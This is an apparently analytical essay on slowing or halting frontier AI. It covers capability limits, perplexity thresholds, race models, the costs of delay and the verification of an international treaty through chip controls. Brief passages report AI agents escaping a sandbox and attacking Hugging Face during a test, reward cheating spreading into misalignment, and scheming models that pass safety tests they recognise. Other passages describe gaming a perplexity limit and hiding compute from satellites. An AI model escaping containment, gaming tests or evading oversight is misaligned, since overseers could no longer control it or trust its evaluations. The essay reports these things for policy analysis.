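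But access alone does not give evaluators the power to delay development. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where some supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. US Federal Reserve supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but the Fed's own review found that they had not acted forcefully enough. An AI evaluator who finds a problem would similarly need a regulator, or at least a binding promise from the company, to turn the finding into a delay.

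The second step could violate competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Companies that jointly postponed better models could face an antitrust case even if safety was their only motive. Amodei accepts that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Congress could exempt such agreements, or make them unnecessary by requiring the same delay of every company.

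President Trump, who has promised never to "stifle" AI, is unlikely to help. There is more support among the companies. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI, and he made his own proposal in November.

### OpenAI's capability limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI but proposes limits on how far AI may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The proposal amounts to a series of conditional pauses, because a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

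According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Altman and Brockman argue for limits partly because humans might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. By this argument, limits would still be needed if alignment were solved.

The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That threshold may be close, since the UK AI Security Institute has found that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the proposal, *People must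 remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

That fairly describes the text, though perhaps not the company's conduct. Constantin also reports that OpenAI suspended the training and testing of its strongest models in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, and that the company says this hurt it competitively. A company can evidently stop for a while when it is alarmed enough, but stopping because of a threshold it agreed to in calmer times would be harder.

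### Perplexity as a yardstick

Setting a shared limit requires a common measure, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Reinforcement learning later teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

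If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … , *p*ₙ to the words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose the model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, and the perplexity is 256^(1/4), or 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 here.

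Perplexity has an advantage over ordinary benchmarks because it keeps falling after models have mastered a set of test questions. It may also be a better basis for limits than compute. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations each, in many cases far less. A cap at 10²⁶, the threshold California and New York use, would not have restricted them.

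Jared Kaplan of Anthropic welcomed the idea and published his company's own figures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's models illustrate the first objection. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that pretraining improved little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. It would have more effect today, since OpenAI's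 pretraining has improved sharply in 2026.

A perplexity limit would give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which could make matters worse. In Anthropic's experiments, cheating that began during reinforcement learning spread into wider misalignment. Mentions of being tested also became more frequent in o3's output during this stage of training.

Developers could game a limit on perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project observe that a model could surely be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Suppose one word in a hundred contains a Z, and a developer trains a model to give each such word a probability of one in a billion. This adds about 0.21 to the loss, enough to raise a perplexity of 4 to 4.9, so the model would look weaker while being almost as useful.

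Pachocki himself acknowledges several difficulties. Companies use different data and split text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any particular dangerous ability, and nobody knows how low it can go. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Developers therefore cannot use a limit to predict which abilities will appear just below it.

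Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, but worse than other ways of pacing, and that it could be part of a better scheme. This seems right. Someone who had to approve every large training run could use perplexity as one of several warning signs, and an embedded evaluator could look for tricks like the missing letter. If it were the only limit, it would mostly change how companies improve their models.

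### Why competitors cut corners

Most of these proposals assume that developers would be more careful if they were not racing. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a small mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so a team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins safely, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

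Suppose the leading team is 0.2 ahead in capability and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up can win by choosing slightly less than 0.4. That would be worth about 0.4 to it, whereas letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. The runner-up will therefore cut its own safety and try to win. The leader has to cut safety as well, until the runner-up no longer gains by trying. This happens at 0.4, when the runner-up would get 0.2 either way. In general, if the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety level is

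*s* = lead ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1

So the race in this example ends in disaster 60% of the time, although both teams understand the danger and neither wants it. More rivals make things worse because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the average risk works out as follows:

| Number of teams | Enmity 0.1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
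|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 42% | 67% |
| 5 | 22% | 67% | 83% |
| 10 | 38% | 82% | 91% |

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities can increase the risk. If two teams with an enmity of 1 know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50% instead of 67%. A team that knows how close its rival is has a stronger reason to reduce safety.

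This could be a reason not to publish perplexity scores. Pachocki concedes that publishing them shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but he considers shared safety measures more urgent. The model cannot settle whether to publish them, because its teams have no way to make an agreement. Real companies might agree to a limit, but probably only if someone could measure it.

The percentages depend on the pessimistic assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that safety always slows development, and that no customer or regulator punishes carelessness. The model therefore excludes the "race to the top" Amodei has long hoped for, in which companies compete to be safe. It is useful for identifying what might help: a larger lead for whoever is ahead, fewer serious competitors, or less fear of what a rival would do after winning. An agreement to share the benefits of AI would address that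 fear without directly slowing anyone.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also restrain one another by threatening sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, call this mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that saw a rival close to superintelligence would fear that the rival would dominate it, or would lose control of the AI and harm everyone. It would therefore have reason to sabotage the project, first through covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if necessary, by attacking the data centres. If every state expects this response, none has much reason to rush to build superintelligence.

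The name recalls nuclear deterrence, but a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas here a state has to act before its rival succeeds. That state must therefore know what is happening inside the rival's data centres and recognise the point at which to strike. If progress is gradual, there may be no such point. A training run for a dangerous system can look much like one for a commercial product, and bombing a data centre does not erase what the rival has learned about algorithms.

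Deterrence must also be very reliable when a state expects to gain a lot from a dash to superintelligence. Suppose sabotage stops a dash with probability *d*, and the state would gain *G* if it succeeded and lose *L* if it failed. The dash has a negative expected value only when *d* is greater than *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). A state that thinks the gain would be ten times the loss will go ahead unless the chance of being stopped exceeds about 91%. Leaders who believe that superintelligence would bring lasting supremacy may think the ratio is much higher.

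Unlike a treaty, deterrence does not require rivals to trust each other. But it gives every state a reason to hide its projects and to plan attacks on other countries' computers, which probably increases what the race model calls enmity. It also does nothing about a company whose government thinks the project is safe.

### What delay costs people now alive

A safe superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing, so more people could die if it is delayed. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient deciding whether to have risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise be fatal.

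About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 60 million a year. If AI would prevent all of these deaths, a two-year delay would mean about 120 million deaths, or 1.5% of the 8 billion people now alive. Extinction would kill all of them, so the delay would save as many of them on average as it loses if it cut the risk of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points, for example from 10% to 8.5%. The exact threshold is a little lower, because an earlier launch saves people only if it goes well. If a 20% risk would remain after the delay, the threshold is 1.2 points.

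The break-even point depends on what one counts:

| Assumption | Reduction in risk that justifies two years' delay |
|---|---|
| AI prevents all deaths, and each life counts equally | 1.5 points |
| AI prevents half of all deaths | 0.75 points |
| AI gives people who would have died 15 more years, and others have 40 years left | 0.6 points |
| AI prevents all deaths, and 100 billion future people count too | 0.11 points |

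The third row counts life-years. Most people who die in a given year are old, so if AI only cures their diseases, they would gain fewer years than an average person would lose if humanity went extinct. If AI restored everyone to youth, the old would have as much to gain as anyone else, and the answer would return to 1.5 points.

A slow medical rollout reduces the deaths caused by delaying AI less than one might expect. If cures take ten years to reach patients, a two-year delay in AI still means two more years of deaths, only later. Pacing does reduce these deaths, because medical researchers can keep using existing AI in the meantime. The only added deaths are then those that more capable AI would have prevented and current AI would not.

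Counting future generations makes the case for delay much stronger, but some people would reject the last row because they argue that nobody is harmed by never being born. Delay also leaves future generations exposed to other dangers that AI might remove, such as engineered pandemics. If these dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, a two-year delay adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, more than the 0.11 points it had to remove.

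### How long to wait

Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average. If successful AI kept everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Launching increases life expectancy if

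(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If AI adds only 20 years to each life, the limit falls to 33%.

This result does not mean that a 97% risk is acceptable. Bostrom's later models add considerations that count against accepting it, most importantly that people can wait while safety improves. The best delay varies widely across these models, but it is usually a few years at most unless the danger starts very high and safety improves slowly. In these models, an earlier launch is better when safety research is very fast, because little waiting is necessary, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

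A simplified version assumes that people die at a yearly rate *m*, that safety research steadily reduces the risk from its starting level at a yearly rate *k*, and that the ordinary years people enjoy while they wait don't count. Waiting then saves more lives than are lost until the risk has fallen to *m* ÷ (*m* + *k*). After that, more people die during each extra month of waiting than the lower risk saves.

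Much depends on *m*. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of one in 40 each year, which fits an average of 40 remaining years. But at that rate 200 million people would die in the next year, more than three times the real number. In reality deaths come later, as today's young people grow old. Here are the best waiting times for an AI that starts with a 20% risk of extinction, at Bostrom's rate and at the actual current one:

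| Safety research halves the risk every | Best wait if 2.5% die each year | Best wait if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |
| 1 year | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 5 years | 1.9 years | 9.8 years |
| 50 years | None | None |

The last column overstates the longer waits, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. It is more accurate for delays of a few years, and it shows that a convenient assumption in Bostrom's model makes waiting look worse than it is.

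His more detailed version distinguishes the time before anyone can build such a system from the time after. He expects the fastest safety progress in the first weeks or months after the system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In that case, the best plan is often to develop it quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Amodei makes the related argument that a pause in 2023 would have been premature.

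Such a plan requires a developer to stop when the commercial and military rewards for continuing are greatest. It also assumes that withholding a finished system keeps people safe. However, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, most of them ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

Bostrom also considers safety tests that more dangerous systems fail more often. A developer can then launch early after a run of passes or wait longer after failures, which works better than any fixed launch date. A scheming model that recognises tests would undermine this strategy, because it would pass however dangerous it was.

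The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, and Bostrom shows that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay. Reluctance to gamble with one's life lengthens it. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing. He finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances, even though at 58 he is more likely than most people to soon face the diseases that AI might cure.

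### What economists' models add

Bostrom mostly counts years of life, while economists have asked how much risk people should accept to become richer. The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as wealth grows. In Charles Jones's 2024 model, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction.

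The planner's answer varies so much because it depends on how quickly extra money loses value. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI would make everyone 50 times richer and that a year of life is now worth six times what a person consumes in it. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, people should accept a risk of up to 39%. If extra money loses value faster, so that even unlimited wealth would add no more than a sixth to the value of a year, the limit drops to 14%. Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also reduces mortality, because extra years lose value more slowly than extra money does.

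Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the one-off risk of launching AI with the risks that build up while humanity waits. Binder was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks than would be best for everyone. Better safety techniques might lead such actors to launch sooner, so sharing the techniques would not always make the world safer.

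Leopold Aschenbrenner concluded in 2020 that, because richer societies spend more on safety, faster economic growth could shorten the period in which humanity can destroy itself but does not yet spend much on preventing it. His model concerns economic growth in general and applies less well if the growth comes from the dangerous technology itself.

All of these models use assumed values for how dangerous AI is and how fast safety research reduces the danger. Researchers who disagree about those values can use the same model to reach opposite conclusions.

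### Stockpiled compute

Critics of a pause warn of a compute overhang. If factories keep making chips while companies are barred from training larger models, unused computing power builds up, and developers can use it all at once when the pause ends. If available compute grows fourfold each year, a two-year pause makes a sudden 16-fold jump possible. Society would lose the chance to learn from the models in between.

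Bostrom had similar doubts about hardware in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of the book, he thought people probably should not celebrate faster computers.

But even after the jump, AI would be no more capable than it would have been at that date without the pause, as long as the pause did not speed up chip production. A pause would probably slow production, because companies that cannot sell better models have less money and less reason to buy hardware. The problem is the sudden change, and a limit that rises in small steps would avoid most of it. This is a reason to prefer pacing to a pause with a fixed end date, or to restrict chips as well as training.

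Better algorithms can accumulate in the same way, and they are harder to restrict. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that companies under a limit on pretraining could spend the time finding better ways to train. AI systems that do research inside the companies could help. A pause that covered large training runs but not automated research into algorithms might therefore end with a bigger jump in capabilities than hardware growth alone would produce.

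### When only the careful slow down

A company that slows alone gives up part of its lead and, judging by the race model, may achieve little. In a three-way race with an enmity of 1, the average risk falls from 75% to 67% if a randomly chosen team leaves, but stays at 75% if the leader leaves. The second and third teams are, on average, as close together as the first and second were, so they have just as much reason to cut corners.

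Anthropic's position is roughly that the leader can do more good by staying in the race and using its lead to work on safety. This is convenient for Anthropic, since every company can tell itself that its rivals are more reckless. The argument also works only while the leader is ahead. Amodei claims that coordinated pacing would give developers the time they need without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. That is true under an agreement that covers every serious competitor, but such an agreement is hard to get.

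### Whether the time would be well spent

Extra time reduces risk only if people use it, and Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. Developers could use the time to apply a method that Apollo Research, with colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has proposed for measuring which training pressures make unwanted traits more common. If the method works, they could remove the causes of misalignment instead of training away the symptoms, but they would need enough time to do this before the next generation of models arrived.

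The smaller the risk of extinction from AI, the larger the share of it a delay must remove to be justified. By the calculation that counts only people now alive, someone who puts the risk at 20% should support a two-year delay if it would remove about a sixteenth of that risk. Someone who puts it at 2% should support the delay only if it would remove about three-quarters. At 1%, no two-year delay would be justified, even if it made AI perfectly safe, unless future generations count or AI would save fewer lives than the calculation assumes. Two researchers could therefore agree on what share of the risk a delay would remove but disagree on whether to delay, because they estimate the risk itself differently.

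## Historical precedents and the problem of verifying an international halt

Governments and scientists have agreed to hold back dangerous technologies before. Five cases come up often in the debate about AI:

| Case | What people gave up | How anyone checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Some gene-splicing experiments for about eight months, then only the most dangerous ones | Funding agencies and local safety committees | Scientists largely complied, and the rules loosened within a few years |
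| Nuclear arms control, from 1963 | Most tests, thousands of US and Soviet warheads and, for most countries, the bomb itself | Satellites, inspectors, cameras and seals | World stockpiles fell from about 70,000 warheads to about 12,000, but nine countries have them |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
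| Human reproductive cloning, from 1997 | Cloned babies | National laws and medical regulators | No confirmed case |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | National reports and measurements of the air | Countries phased out about 99% of the chemicals |

### How far AI resembles each case

In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. Scientists observed the pause until a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety rules in February 1975. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants, then relaxed them as the work proved safer than expected.

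AI researchers have raised a similar alarm, and more than a thousand employees of leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But AI companies would have to hold back their main product, whereas the biologists gave up a few months of mostly academic work. The biologists' main funder could also punish anyone who broke the rules, and no single funder has that power over AI companies.

Nuclear arms control is a closer match, because rival governments thought the weapons vital to their survival and still limited them. They first limited what they could check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's governance team, notes that the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. By the 1990s the United States and Russia were allowing hundreds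 of inspections on their own soil.

But inspectors can miss undeclared activity. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites but did not discover a large secret weapons programme. Humanity has survived some failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, one such failure in a treaty against it could cause human extinction.

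The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent. The Soviet Union helped sponsor it, then set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that developed weapons as part of a programme employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected in 1989.

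Like biological weapons, AI is hard to police because the same building can be used for permitted or forbidden work and know-how is easy to copy. However, training the most capable AI still takes large numbers of specialised chips, while a biological weapons laboratory can be small and use ordinary equipment.

Human cloning is the weakest comparison because few people wanted to do it. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 reconstructed eggs, so cloning a person would have been very risky, and it offered little profit and no military advantage. Most scientists in He Jiankui's field also opposed creating gene-edited babies, but he did it anyway, and the public found out only after the twins were born in 2018.

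The Montreal Protocol worked best, for reasons that apply only partly to AI. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes soon became affordable. Member countries restricted trade with those that stayed out, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the switch. Cheating also left traces in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11. Other scientists traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

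Advanced chips also come from very few companies, and trade restrictions could give countries a reason to join a treaty. But no instrument can detect a training run from another continent, and there is no safe substitute for a more capable general AI. The closest substitute would be specialised AI for medicine or driving, which MIRI's draft would still allow.

Supporters of a halt are likely to choose precedents that turned out well, which is a form of selection bias. A sceptic could choose the 1899 Hague declaration against shells that spread poison gas, which did not prevent gas warfare in 1915. Secrecy also makes the record look better than it is, since hidden violations count as compliance until somebody exposes them. Governments are also most willing to give up the technologies they want least. For example, the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, when it already had a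 nuclear arsenal to deter its enemies.

Five selected cases therefore cannot show how likely an AI treaty is to succeed. Scher and colleagues make a similarly limited claim about their own precedents. They think the precedents show that governments can adopt such measures, but not that the measures would work for AI. The five cases are more useful as evidence about verification. Limits on nuclear weapons and CFCs lasted longer under pressure than the ban on biological weapons, and in both cases outsiders had something physical to measure.

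### Why verification starts with chips

Compute is the most measurable input to AI progress. Data and algorithms also matter, but anyone can copy those over the internet, while chips have to be made in a factory. Most AI chips are Nvidia designs, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only three firms produce the fast memory AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is developing its own supply chain, so this concentration may not last.

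The chips also need a lot of power and cooling. The usual unit is the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and a data centre with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts continuously.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They expect the first two to remain feasible and the third to fail first, as dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips. Both work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which wants governments to act on these risks, so they had no obvious motive to find a weakness in chip controls.

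### Four ways to check, and how ready they are

A chip register would record each chip's identity, owner and location from the factory onwards. Governments could soon start registering new chips, because they would have to monitor only a few companies. In the worst case, they could stop production until tracking was in place. Existing chips would be harder to register. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Finding a chip's owner is also easier than finding its location. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, located the buildings that house about 15% of the total.

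Site inspection is the most mature method because the IAEA already inspects nuclear facilities. It monitors more than 700 of them, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. An AI agency could copy many of the IAEA's procedures, but no international body yet has the legal right or the staff to inspect data centres.

Inspectors must also know where to go. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Large sites have distinctive cooling equipment, but a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. Nobody was trying to hide the sites in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal.

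Workload checks, which establish what the chips are doing, are the least ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes combining checks built into the chips with outside devices, such as network taps and power sensors, and with information from staff. Inspectors could also rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match.

A cruder method is to slow the connections between chips. In 2025, training needed much faster connections than running a finished model, so inspectors could limit their speed to let a data centre serve users but not train a large model. Reinforcement learning may weaken the method, because much of its computing goes into having the model attempt tasks, which looks like ordinary use.

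Scher and colleagues accept an estimate of two to five years to develop security features on chips that a government could not covertly defeat. Adding these features to existing chips might take another one or two years, while replacing the chips instead might take about four, so the total would be three to nine years. Until then, a treaty would depend on inspectors at the sites. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off, which already works but also prevents their legitimate use.

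Whistleblowers can reveal what no camera sees, as Pasechnik did. Some protection exists already, for example in California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, but no international scheme offers asylum to people who expose a government's secret AI project. If each member of a project has an independent chance *p* of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

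With *p* at 1%, a project of 100 people has a 63% chance of exposure each year. The Soviet programme employed far more people and ran for about 15 years before a senior scientist defected, so a police state can evidently keep *p* far below 1%. Automated research would also help a cheater by reducing *n*. If AI agents did most of the work and only 20 people knew about it, the yearly chance of exposure would fall to 18%, even with *p* still at 1%.

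### MIRI's draft treaty

The November 2025 draft would use all four methods to prevent superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They think a US–Chinese pause that bound nobody else would gain perhaps a couple of years. The main limits are:

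| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, apart from approved exceptions such as self-driving cars |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty | Banned above 10²³ operations |
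| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, used about 38 times as much compute as the ceiling allows. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling this low because nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not improve them much.

Members would have 120 days to declare their clusters and move the chips into monitored facilities. Taiwan could take part without formally joining, as it does with IAEA inspections. The halt might last for decades, until alignment researchers had many years of success and broad agreement that their methods worked.

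The limit of 16 chips is meant to make illegal training too slow to be worthwhile. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. If a cluster achieves 40% of that speed, reaching 10²⁴ operations takes

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 158 million seconds

or about five years. Scher and colleagues make a more cautious calculation with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast, and 50% utilisation. They get two years.

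For larger secret clusters, with the same assumptions as in the five-year example, the times are much shorter:

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years | Two servers, which fit in any office |
| 100 | 10 months | 800 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 80 years | Can have the same cooling equipment as a hospital |
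| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years | Usually visible to satellites, unless someone conceals it |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months | Difficult to conceal |

The draft's ceiling is therefore far below what satellites can enforce. A hidden cluster one-tenth the size they reliably detect could exceed it within a month. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined set the ban at 10²⁷ operations, which would be much easier to verify because a violator would need a very large site or many years. But that limit is a thousand times the draft's and would leave developers room to train much more capable AI. At present it is hard to set a cap that is both easy to enforce and low enough to stop progress.

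A fixed compute cap becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would in three years achieve as much as one of 27 × 10²⁴ does today. To hold capability steady, the authorities would have to cut the cap from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²² operations, and the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 H100s to less than one. They would soon be monitoring ordinary people's computers.

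For this reason the draft also bans research into more efficient training, better AI chips, and ways to spread training across scattered sites. Research is much harder to monitor than chips, but Scher and colleagues think monitoring it may be feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible checks, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but some are not ready to use. A small group with a new idea and ordinary computers might escape all of them.

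The inspection rules in MIRI's draft treaty also have a serious gap. If a member suspects a secret site, its inspectors can demand access within 24 hours, but only if the executive council agrees unanimously. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each power would rely on its own spies and satellites to catch the other. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its own council votes to stop it.

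Another part of the draft may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because they thought the AIs of August 2025 could do little to advance superintelligence just by running. That no longer seems true, since METR, in its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, attributed most of the recent acceleration in capabilities to AI. Verifying a halt that began now would also require checking what existing AIs were working on inside the data centres, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive.

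### Where diplomacy stands

No government has proposed anything close to this treaty. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese government still used "AI" in its text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

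The channel could help if one country's agents attack the other's computers and the victim has to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate. But Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

Before the leaders of the United States and China met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would be a modest step towards verification, because inspectors from both countries would need to agree on what a test result means.

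The November meeting, in Shenzhen, produced an agreement on a different subject. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This could reduce the danger of an accidental war, but it does not limit how capable AI becomes. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi also called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same summit.

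Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. Such controls give the United States practice in tracking chips. They also encourage China to build its own supply chain, which would make a future register harder to enforce. Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to make its own.

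The broadest call came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who asked governments at a summit in Barbados on 23 November to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation of advanced models. Emmanuel Macron told the summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call in order to sell their products, much as the Montreal Protocol used trade to pressure countries that had not joined.

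Guterres is asking for managed development, not a halt, and he leaves office at the end of December. His framework could still create the inspectors and testing standards that a halt would need. The main obstacle is the United States. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

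### Distrust, secret projects and concentrated power

Sceptics doubt that the United States and China could trust each other enough to stop. Bessent, for example, regards America's lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Advocates of a halt answer that arms control is meant for countries that distrust each other, and that the United States and the Soviet Union signed verifiable treaties while aiming thousands of warheads at each other.

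The answer is sound, but those treaties took a long time. The two countries banned most nuclear tests in 1963 but did not agree to extensive inspections on each other's territory until 1987. If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, negotiators will not have 24 years. Scher and colleagues propose building up to the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The incident channel could be one of these measures, though at the current pace the later stages might come too late.

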